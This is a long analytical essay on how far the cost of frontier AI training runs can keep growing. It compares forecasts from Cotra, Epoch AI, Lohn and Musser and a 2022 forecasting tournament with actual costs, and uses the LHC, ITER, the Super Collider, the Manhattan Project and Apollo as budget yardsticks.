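Epoch AI's two forecasts can so far be tested only on their early years. The simple extrapolation implies a record training cost of about $100 million in mid-2025, about a fifth of Grok 4's estimated $490 million. The adjusted forecast implies about $480 million, which is close to that estimate. This supports the adjusted forecast's starting cost, but half a year is too short to test its growth rate.

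### When the trend broke

The forecasters were right that tenfold annual growth would end, but it had nearly stopped before any of them published. Lyzhov (2021) found in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, about twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 in 2017, whereas the old trend would have produced nine doublings over that period. To return to the trend line in 2021, a developer would have needed a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

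Lohn and Musser also saw a sign that growth might be slowing. They calculated that, on the trend line, a model released the same day as GPT-3 would have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, more than five times what GPT-3 used. Elsewhere in their report, however, they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

The slowdown looks especially abrupt because the last system in OpenAI's trend was AlphaGo Zero, the outlier that also distorted Epoch AI's 2023 growth rate for the largest systems. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost several thousand times as much as a typical notable system of its time, and no known run cost more for about four years.

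Growth then resumed more slowly, at about 5 times a year (4 to 6 in Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval), or a doubling roughly every five months. Over the whole period from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 2.8 times a year. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

When the break came, the most expensive run had cost about $10 million, one two-thousandth of Carey's ceiling for a private company, so a lack of money cannot explain it. More likely, the early growth was a one-time catch-up. AlexNet's developers trained it on two GPUs. Large companies already owned far more chips than that, and once researchers had worked out how to use many in parallel, they could increase compute a thousandfold without straining anyone's budget. Later increases required companies to buy new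 hardware specifically for training.

### Slower growth and the role of compute

A growth rate can become unsustainable long before spending reaches its limit. If cost growth slows from tenfold to threefold a year, the old trend has ended, but budgets still rise about 240-fold in five years. Showing that budgets have peaked requires evidence of how much developers can pay, which the past growth rate does not provide.

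Some writers went further and argued that AI progress itself would have to slow, or come from somewhere other than compute. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel pointed out that OpenAI's trend could be a reason for pessimism. His argument, as summarised in *On AI and Compute* (2019), was that if recent progress took such enormous increases in compute, each increase had achieved less than people thought, and the increases could not continue at that pace.

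Lohn and Musser therefore expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and progress to depend more on better algorithms and on applications designed for particular problems. They advised governments to put more effort into training and attracting researchers than into outspending rivals on computing power. As possible evidence of the shift, they suggested that OpenAI had turned from building a larger model to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products.

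Two examples in their report can be used to check this. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, would take 7,600 GPUs a full year, or 67 million chip-hours, and cost about $200 million. OpenAI released the real GPT-4 fourteen months later, after a run of about 57 million chip-hours. They also estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered affordable for a nation-state. At the chip speed they assumed, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4. A private company carried out a run of that size three and a half years after their report, for about a quarter of the price.

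Fivefold growth a year was slower than the old trend, but it was enough for Grok 4 to use about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. The prediction that developers would have to move away from scaling was therefore wrong for at least the following three years. We can't infer from this how much of the improvement in AI came from compute, because algorithms improved over the same period.

The ceilings have also risen. Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company was based on 2017 research budgets. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of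 2026. A single run could not use all of this money. But budgets that grow threefold or fourfold a year are keeping up with or outpacing most estimates of growth in the cost of a run. As long as that continues, the formula gives no date at which costs overtake budgets.

Anthropic's spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long either, because it would equal US GDP in about five years. As with the 2018 trend, this proves that the growth rate must fall, but not when it will fall or how much the company will be spending by then.

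### The cost of lower error rates

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated what it would cost to reach particular levels of accuracy, whether or not anyone could pay. It used data from 1,058 papers and other benchmark results to measure how error rates fell as compute rose in image recognition, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text.

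The first argument is theoretical. Deep learning works well when a model has more parameters than training examples, so parameters have to grow along with data. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so it grows with the square of the data. Statistical error falls, at best, with the square root of the data. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as much data and sixteen times as much compute.

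The measured relationship was much steeper. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance (the 95 per cent interval runs from 7 to 13.9), so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much compute. The best systems in 2020 had an error rate of 11.5 per cent and cost roughly $1 million to train. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5 per cent would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost $100 billion, and that reaching 1 per cent would cost 10²⁰ dollars, about a million times the output of the world economy.

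These projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about as well but implied that a 5 per cent error rate would cost 10¹⁹ dollars. The lower figure of $100 billion is consistent with their second estimate, of about the fourteenth power, which they derived from the hardware and training times reported in papers. With the ninth power, the same error rate would cost about $2 billion.

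In an online discussion, *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the writer Gwern criticised the paper for ignoring controlled experiments in which researchers had scaled up a fixed design. Thompson and colleagues had instead compared results from unrelated papers, which differ in much more than compute. These differences, along with errors in the compute figures, can hide part of the benefit of compute, which would make further progress look more expensive than it is. But when Thompson and colleagues looked only at the best performance for a given amount of compute, they found an even steeper requirement, the eleventh power.

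A more basic limitation is that the projections assume methods and prices stay at their 2020 level, while algorithms keep getting more efficient. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, an older image-recognition model, halved every 17 months. In translation, a newer design outperformed one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Thompson and colleagues similarly found in their own data that three years of better algorithms helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

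At that rate, algorithms alone would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in fifteen years. If price-performance also improves by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and spending on the largest runs grows by 0.38, the three together would supply it in six years, and the final run would cost about $200 million instead of $100 billion. This calculation may be too optimistic. Thompson and colleagues warned that efficiency gains might help more in matching old results than in setting new records, and that finding better algorithms might itself take more compute.

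Neil Thompson and his co-authors did not expect anyone to pay the costs they projected, and offered them as a measure of how much more efficient the field would need to become. In October 2020 Thompson, the lead author, told Synced (2020), an AI news site, that on the existing path the cost of training a system would rise from millions or tens of millions of dollars to "hundreds of millions or billions". Five years later, the record was about half a billion dollars, in line with his forecast, and companies had proved willing to pay it.

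### The calculation with present figures

Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. If the record training cost grows 2.4 times a year, it will reach $300 billion, about 1 per cent of current US GDP, in a little over seven years, in late 2032. The table shows how many years it would take with other growth rates and ceilings.

| Growth in cost per year | $30 billion | $300 billion | $3 trillion |
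|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 8.9 | 13.9 | 18.9 |
| 2.4 times | 4.7 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| 3.5 times | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

All of these times start from mid-2025. If no model since then has cost more to train than Grok 4, the dates shift more than a year later.

The date is slightly earlier if we count the purchase price of hardware instead of its amortised cost. Colossus cost $7 billion as of mid-2025. If the cost of a cluster grew from there by a factor of 1.9 a year, it would reach $300 billion in about 2031.

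Growth may also slow well before then. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs, and Epoch AI expects developers to stop lengthening them in about 2027, when runs reach around nine months. If developers did not make up for this by using more chips, the cost of a run would then grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year and reach $300 billion in about 2036.

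## The Large Hadron Collider and other physics facilities as yardsticks

To estimate how long training costs can keep rising, several writers have looked for a ceiling in the cost of the largest scientific instruments. They usually choose the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to collide protons at nearly the speed of light, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The collider is an attractive comparison because it was extremely expensive and governments paid for it, but writers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

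### Two uses of the comparison

Lohn and Musser used physics budgets to show how quickly training costs would become implausible. Their trend line passed the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory in California ($3.5 billion), in October 2022 and that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023. They accepted that governments had paid such sums for basic science, but wrote that spending as much on one model as on the Higgs search "seems improbable in the near term". This was one of their reasons for expecting the trend to break.

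Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had used the same kind of comparison in 2020 to argue that money was not the obstacle. GPT-3 had just appeared, and he put its cost at about $5 million. He called the compute budgets a competitor would need "still trivial in terms of Big Science". He said that ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, was using more than 5,000 times as much money. He also cited the LHC, at over $9 billion in 2010 dollars, and the $2 billion that the United States had spent on the Superconducting Super Collider, which it never finished. Gwern argued that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the hardware, staff and money to train larger models, but had not done so because they did not believe scaling would work.

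The two claims concern very different budgets, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gwern expected the next few steps, models with trillions of parameters, to cost between $10 million and $100 million, at most about 1 per cent of his figure for the LHC. Lohn and Musser asked whether anyone would spend more than Gwern's full LHC figure. In a footnote, Gwern also made what he called an irresponsible extrapolation, to a cost far beyond any physics budget. He calculated that matching people's ability to predict text might take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices.

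Each claim has held up for the budgets its author had in mind. Grok 4's estimated training cost of $490 million is one-seventh of Lohn and Musser's figure for the National Ignition Facility and one twenty-seventh of their figure for the Higgs search. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern expected a $10 million run to become a routine operating expense over the following two years, and runs costing several times as much have since become common.

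A lack of money did not cause the slowdown that kept training runs far below the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, so the gap doesn't make physics budgets a good guide to AI budgets.

### What the facilities cost

Published figures for the LHC range from $4 billion to more than $13 billion, mainly because they cover different things. CERN's *Cost comparisons* (2010) gave 4.6 billion Swiss francs, or $4 billion, and compared this to the cost of three skyscrapers or two seasons of Formula 1 racing. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Higgs boson by the numbers* (2012) put the cost of building it at $10 billion.

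The lowest figures cover only materials. According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, materials for the machine cost CHF 3.76 billion, including research, testing and work on the smaller accelerators that feed it. An older CERN breakdown adds CHF 1.22 billion for staff, which brings the machine to CHF 4.98 billion. CERN's total, including computing and its share of the cost of the detectors that record collisions, was CHF 6.51 billion.

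Other institutes paid for most of the detectors, which cost about CHF 1.5 billion altogether. Including their share, building the LHC cost between CHF 7.5 billion and CHF 8 billion. This excludes the main tunnel, which CERN had dug for an earlier collider.

Running the LHC is also expensive. CERN allocated about CHF 1.1 billion a year to it directly from 2009 to 2012.

Lohn and Musser's figure of $13.25 billion comes from a 2012 Forbes article. An IBTimes report on that article breaks the sum into $4.75 billion for construction, $5 billion for experiments and about $1 billion a year for operation. Subtracting the first two items leaves $3.5 billion, or three and a half years of operation, which is roughly the time from the start of 2009 to the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. The total therefore covers all costs up to the discovery. The $5 billion for experiments is more than three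 times CERN's figure for the detectors, so it probably includes years of work by outside researchers. CERN's figures imply a total of about CHF 11.6 billion for the same period.

ITER's cost is harder to establish, because its members supply most of the parts and bear their own costs. Since the project revised its schedule in 2024, estimates have been around €25 billion. Gwern's multiple of 5,000 implies a similar sum in dollars.

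CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometres around. Its first stage would cost CHF 15 billion, or about $19 billion. CERN's governing council chose the collider as the preferred next project on 22 May 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*. A final decision is due in 2028, and the machine would start up in the mid-2040s.

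CERN does not yet have the money for the collider. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) reports that CERN expects member states to provide half and hopes for €3 billion from the European Union. Private donors have pledged €860 million. That leaves a gap of about CHF 4 billion. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to paying for it from the EU's long-term budget, and Britain wants to cut its particle physics spending by 30 per cent. Canelli's *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026) called construction "far from guaranteed". In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about €16 billion and reported that CERN still faced difficult funding negotiations.

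The table converts these costs to approximate 2026 dollars. It multiplies 1993 dollars by 2.3, 2009 dollars by 1.5 and 2012 dollars by 1.45, roughly the rise in American consumer prices. It converts each Swiss franc spent on the LHC to $1.30, CERN's 2010 exchange rate adjusted for the same inflation. The AI figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Project | What the figure covers | Original figure | 2026 dollars |
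|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | one training run, amortised hardware and energy | $490 million | $0.5 billion |
| Super Collider | money spent before cancellation | $2 billion, 1993 | $5 billion |
| National Ignition Facility | construction | $3.5 billion, about 2009 | $5 billion |
| LHC | machine, materials only | CHF 3.8 billion | $5 billion |
| Colossus, June 2025 | purchase of computing hardware | $7 billion | $7 billion |
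| LHC | construction with staff and all detectors | CHF 7.5–8 billion | $10 billion |
| LHC | everything up to the Higgs discovery (Forbes) | $13.25 billion, 2012 | $19 billion |
| Future Circular Collider | construction of the first stage | CHF 15 billion | $19 billion |
| Super Collider | last estimate for construction | $11 billion, 1993 | $25 billion |
| ITER | construction | €25 billion | $30 billion |
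| New Carlisle data centre | all capital costs | $35 billion | $35 billion |

### Years of use

Lohn and Musser compared two different kinds of cost. They priced training at cloud rental rates, which covered only the chip time each model used, but their figure for the Higgs search included the full price of the collider. The LHC was still usable after physicists found the Higgs boson. CERN planned to close it for an upgrade from July 2026, restart it around 2030 and run it for at least another decade. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) gives 2041 as the end of its life.

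Spreading the collider's $10 billion construction cost over 30 years, at about $330 million a year, makes the comparison fairer. Operation adds $1.4 billion a year at the 2009–2012 rate, for an annual total of about $1.8 billion. On this basis, the three and a half years up to the discovery cost about $6 billion, a third of the $19 billion in the table, and the Grok 4 run cost about as much as three months of the LHC. The run also used about half as much electricity as the LHC and its experiments use in a year.

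Governments also committed to spend far more than the construction cost. Thirty years of operation at $1.4 billion a year would cost more than $40 billion, four times as much as construction. However, governments could spread these payments over decades. CERN and its partners built the LHC between 1996 and 2008, at an average cost of less than $1 billion a year. xAI assembled a cluster of similar cost in far less time.

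Parts of a collider can last for generations. CERN started building the LHC's tunnel in 1983 for an earlier collider, which collided electrons. The tunnel for the Future Circular Collider would account for half of the first stage's construction cost, but it would house one machine from 2045 to 2070 and a more powerful one after that. An AI chip, by contrast, loses more than a quarter of its value in a year at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use. A developer therefore needs to recover its money within a few years and buy new hardware to stay at the frontier, which limits how much it can afford to spend at once.

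If a training run fails, the developer can use the cluster for another run, use it to serve customers or rent it out, whereas nobody else has much use for a ring of collider magnets. The developer therefore risks much less on a single run than the price of the cluster, while nearly the whole construction cost of a collider is at risk until the machine works.

### Who pays, and for what

The LHC's budget reflects what governments chose to pay for knowledge about fundamental physics, and they could have paid more. IBTimes pointed out that the Higgs search cost less over 14 years than NASA's budget for a single year, then about $17.7 billion. Roughly half of CERN's funding came from Germany, France and Britain, for which it was a minor expense. A physics budget is therefore a poor guide to the most a rich country could raise, and an even poorer guide to the most a company would invest for profit.

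Private donors have given physics much less than governments have. They pledged €860 million for the Future Circular Collider, a large gift but only about 5 per cent of its cost. CERN's remaining funding gap is CHF 4 billion, or about $5 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which it could do because its investors expect future revenue.

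The expectation of profit allows a much higher ceiling, but also makes it less secure. Physicists can learn something even from a collider that finds no new particles, whereas a company can't repay its lenders if nobody wants to use its model. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an online essay written soon after GPT-3 appeared, argued that technology companies could already afford a model costing $1 billion, and that spending beyond that would depend on how well the model worked. Investors would supply far more money if it was clearly better than people at a wide range of economic activities. Otherwise, growth in spending would slow.

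Willingness to pay can also change faster in business than in government. In 2022, Gwern predicted that large technology companies would be too worried about bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important mistake, because the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT frightened them into dropping their caution. CERN's physicists, by contrast, began thinking about the LHC in the early 1980s, got approval in 1994 and started it up in 2008.

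Another difference is that the world has only one LHC. CERN's members shared the cost, with contributions from non-members Japan, the United States and India. Physicists have a reason to avoid building two similar machines. Swissinfo reports that China has put off a decision on its own 100-kilometre collider until 2030 and has shown interest in working on CERN's instead. Such cooperation allows a facility to cost more than any one participant would pay.

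The money available for AI training is divided between companies that each train their own, often similar, models, so the industry can spend many times the cost of the LHC without any single run coming close to it. Competition may lead a company to spend more for fear of falling behind, but it may also reduce the company's earnings if customers can easily switch to a rival. *Are we in an AI overhang?* noted that trained models lack the intellectual-property protection that lets drug companies recover their research costs, but doubted that this would matter much while AI still had so much human work to take over. If much less of that work remains, competition could lower the ceiling for a single run even as the total market grows.

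### The cancellation of the Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider shows how a public project can reach its spending ceiling. The United States began building it in Texas, with a planned ring of 87 kilometres and about three times the collision energy of the LHC. The Department of Energy expected it to cost $4.4 billion in 1987, but the estimate rose to more than $8 billion by 1991 and about $11 billion by 1993. That October, the House of Representatives voted 282 to 143 against continuing, and Congress cancelled the project.

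When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. That spending was not a good reason to continue, because Congress could not recover most of the money whatever it decided. The relevant question was whether the finished machine would be worth the remaining cost, which had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $9 billion, despite the $2 billion already spent.

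The United States could have afforded to finish the Superconducting Super Collider. The full $11 billion was less than 0.2 per cent of one year's GDP, and the government would have spread it over more than a decade. The limit on spending was political, but we can't conclude that it lay between $4.4 billion and $11 billion, because Congress was also under pressure to reduce the federal deficit and might have cancelled a cheaper collider too.

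Canelli recalls that many at Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, were still quietly sad about the loss of the Super Collider when she arrived as a doctoral student. The search for the Higgs boson continued with the LHC, which CERN's council approved fourteen months after the vote. The LHC was less powerful but could use an existing tunnel. In 2026 dollars, it cost about $10 billion to build, compared with the Super Collider's last estimate of $25 billion.

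An AI company that depends on outside money could face a similar decision. Its investors may refuse to provide more if costs keep rising but the expected benefits do not, and the money they have already spent gives them no reason to continue. A cheaper way to get a similar result could also make an expensive run hard to justify, even if the company could afford it.

The Super Collider is less useful as a model of how AI spending would fall. It depended on one legislature, whereas AI companies raise money from customers, lenders and many investors, who are unlikely to all withdraw at once. A company can also cut back gradually, because a tenth of a cluster can still train a smaller model, whereas a tenth of a collider ring is useless. Cost overruns are also less of a risk for a training run, because the developer can calculate most of the cost in advance from the number of chips and the planned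 length of the run, though they remain a risk for the data centres. These comparisons don't give a dollar figure for the most a company would spend.

### AI spending compared with the LHC

No training run is known to have cost as much as the LHC. Grok 4 cost $490 million, about 5 per cent of the collider's construction cost of roughly $10 billion and less than 3 per cent of Forbes's figure for the Higgs search, about $19 billion after inflation. If the record training cost has kept growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year since mid-2025, it will reach $10 billion between late 2027 and late 2028, and $19 billion within about another year. By the same extrapolation, the record was approaching the collider's amortised cost of $1.8 billion a year by mid-2026, so a single run may already cost as much as a year of the LHC.

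The hardware in the AI cluster Colossus in mid-2025 cost more than the LHC machine, though less than the machine and its detectors together. The New Carlisle data centre, at $35 billion, has cost more than three times as much as the whole LHC. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the data centre's capital costs include buildings, while the LHC's exclude the main tunnel. But a new tunnel for the LHC would add only about $3 billion, based on the cost per kilometre of the Future Circular Collider's tunnel.

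Leading AI companies can now spend at least as much on computing as the LHC cost to build. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly the price of the collider. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute that year, roughly enough to build the LHC and run it for three decades. Only part of this money could go to a single training run.

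## One per cent of national income: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and state spending

Forecasters who wanted a higher ceiling than a physics budget used two of the US government's largest technology projects as precedents. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Carey had such projects in mind in 2018 when he set his limit for the US government at $200 billion, about 1 per cent of GDP. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cited both projects when she capped spending on a single training run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Epoch AI used the same share in its 2023 forecast. That share has become the usual upper limit in AI forecasting, although neither project seems to have cost that much in any one year.

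### What the two projects cost

Stine (2009) compared the budgets of the two projects in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to the US Congress. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, and Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen. Each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. The Manhattan Project peaked at 1 per cent of total federal spending and Apollo at 2.2 per cent.

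Other writers give very different shares. The table converts each share to dollars using a GDP of $30.5 trillion, the mid-2025 figure used for the calculations in Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025).

| Source | Manhattan Project | Apollo | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stine | 0.4% ($122 billion) | 0.4% ($122 billion) | peak year |
| Berg and Ho | 0.4% ($122 billion) | 0.8% ($244 billion) | peak year, with all of NASA counted as Apollo |
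| Carey | 1% ($305 billion) | 0.5% ($150 billion) | probably the total for the Manhattan Project and one year of Apollo |
| Lohn and Musser | – | 2.2% ($670 billion) | probably federal outlays, misread as GDP |
| Cotra | 1.7% ($520 billion) | 3.6% ($1.1 trillion) | five years and four years added together |

Lohn and Musser's 2.2 per cent equals Apollo's peak share of federal outlays, so they probably mistook one measure for the other. Carey's 1 per cent is about right for the Manhattan Project's total cost, because US GDP in 1945 was roughly $230 billion.

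Berg and Ho's 0.8 per cent covers everything NASA did. Stine found that Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so the whole agency would have received about 0.6 per cent of GDP. The two sources seem to count NASA's spending differently. Estimates of Apollo's total cost vary too, with another NASA account giving $25.4 billion, probably because it includes later flights that reused Apollo spacecraft.

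Cotra's figure for Apollo looks too high. Four years at 0.4 per cent would total 1.6 per cent, and even four years of NASA's entire budget, at 0.8 per cent, would total only 3.2 per cent.

Adjusting for inflation gives much lower costs than any of these conversions. Stine put the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $33 billion and $150 billion in today's dollars. By that measure, Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has cost as much as the Manhattan Project. Converting by share of GDP gives a larger number because the economy has grown so much since the 1940s. The GDP share is the better measure of the burden a country accepted, while the inflation-adjusted figure is closer to what the same work would cost now.

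The choice has much less effect on when training costs would reach the ceiling. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, raising the ceiling from $33 billion to $1.1 trillion delays that by only four years.

### Cotra's spending model

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would dramatically speed up economic growth. One input was a forecast of the most anyone would spend on compute for a single training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reproduces Cotra's reasons for this forecast, which had three stages.

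Cotra expected the first $1 billion training run in 2025, which would require spending to double about every six months. She thought this fit the recent trend and that companies such as Google could afford it. She believed several companies would be excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced promising research but little revenue. She guessed that companies had already spent between $2 million and $8 million on models they had not released.

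For 2025 to 2040, she based her estimate on how much a company could raise if it had a chance of building transformative AI. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Large technology companies were typically worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought one might borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value for such a project, which would provide another $100 billion to $500 billion. These companies would also grow if AI kept improving, so she guessed that one could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by 2040.

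Only part of this would pay for the final run. Cotra estimated that a whole project, including salaries, data and experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the run's compute, which left about $100 billion for that compute. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending would have to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two years.

In the last stage, spending reaches 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP and then grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3 per cent a year. Cotra considered using a share of world output but chose national GDP because it had more precedents for comparison, and because she expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within something the size of a country.

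The formula for years left gives the date when the cap takes effect. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3 per cent growth it would be about $24 trillion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, so the cap would start at roughly $240 billion, or 240 times the cost of the first $1 billion run. A doubling every two years is 0.151 orders of magnitude a year, and the cap itself rises by 0.013:

years until the cap = log₁₀(240) ÷ (0.151 − 0.013) ≈ 17

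Spending would therefore reach the cap in about 2042, at around $400 billion. Hadshar gives the doubling time in Cotra's model as 2.5 years, which moves the date to 2047. Both dates are slightly early, because Cotra assumed growth would slow as spending approached the cap. So for at least the first 15 years, her forecast depended on what companies could raise, and the Manhattan Project and Apollo had little influence on it.

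In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra described her forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms as simple trendlines "which I didn't put very much thought into". She now thought profitable applications could draw in more investment than past trends suggested. But technology shares had fallen sharply, and she considered a $1 billion training run by 2025 a little less likely than before. Her median date for transformative AI still moved from 2050 to 2040, mainly for reasons unrelated to spending.

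### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the same quantities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question that corresponds to one of Cotra's inputs.

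The median forecast was that the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute. The forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that this record would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters | Estimates of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $192 million (Gemini Ultra, 2023); $490 million (Grok 4, 2025) |
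| Time for spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years from 2024 | about 9 months from 2015 to 2023 |

The superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of at least five. OpenAI had probably spent more than $35 million on training GPT-4 before the tournament closed. The record training cost passed the superforecasters' implied figure for 2050 about 25 years early. The tournament's experts tended to give figures closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did, but very few of the experts specialised in AI.

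Cotra's forecast for 2025 was about twice the cost of Grok 4. Her short-term forecast was much less accurate. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, when the most expensive known model had cost about $3 million. The record then doubled a little faster than every six months until Grok 4. She had therefore overestimated how much developers were already spending and underestimated how fast spending would grow, and these errors largely cancelled out in her 2025 forecast.

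A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls Cotra "pretty close on willingness to spend". It attributes most of the error in her timelines to algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 per cent a year and later data put at about 200 per cent. The praise is fair for the level of spending in 2025, but her growth rate after that is still untested. Her model puts the record training cost at $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion in mid-2026, about where it would be if it had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year since Grok 4. The two paths diverge quickly after that. If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would reach 1 per cent of GDP in late 2032, a decade earlier than in her model.

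### Why the superforecasters were too low

According to the written summaries that Hadshar quotes, participants with low forecasts mostly started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Those with high forecasts started from a much larger figure, such as a technology company's budget or a megaproject's share of GDP, and assumed that spending would rise towards it.

One team with a low forecast wrote that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years, with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in the same range as Google's much later PaLM. But DeepMind's game-playing systems of 2017 were outliers, which made them a misleading starting point. Another such team cited Carey's forecast, which was a good reason to reject tenfold annual growth but not evidence for 9 per cent.

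Participants also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google and to a shortage of training text. One team predicted that GPT-4 would be little larger than Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size, but developers used those savings to train larger models and increased their budgets as well. Other participants correctly expected competition between rich companies and growing AI revenue to push up spending.

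The low spending forecast fits a wider pattern. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts on AI. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did worse than both a rule that predicted no change and a rule that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Predicting only a small change from the present is sensible for such questions, but it fails badly for a cost that doubles every nine months.

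Forecasts of AI depend heavily on assumptions about spending. Cotra's model gave a 46 per cent chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' median inputs, it gives about 20 per cent, and the median date moves to around 2090. The doubling time of spending was the largest single cause of the difference. The superforecasters' own median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was only 3.75 per cent, so many of them would probably have rejected other parts of the model too.

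### A national project in numbers

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The Department of Energy has also compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho estimated what such a programme could train by the end of 2027 if the government combined the country's private AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as it did at the height of Apollo. They said they were neither predicting nor recommending one.

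Their calculation starts with $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money. In the first year, a dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and the amount rises by 30 per cent each year. The three purchases together buy as much as 3.99 purchases at first-year prices (1 + 1.3 + 1.69):

capacity = 0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

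An 8-bit number format doubles the speed. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation would then use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho checked this result against Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion after depreciation and projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. A national project that combined all this hardware would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, which they say could deliver about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the utilisation and number format of the first calculation, the total is nearer 1.8 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure is 400 times the compute of Grok 4 and about 10,000 times that of GPT-4, and they put it about two years ahead of the existing trend.

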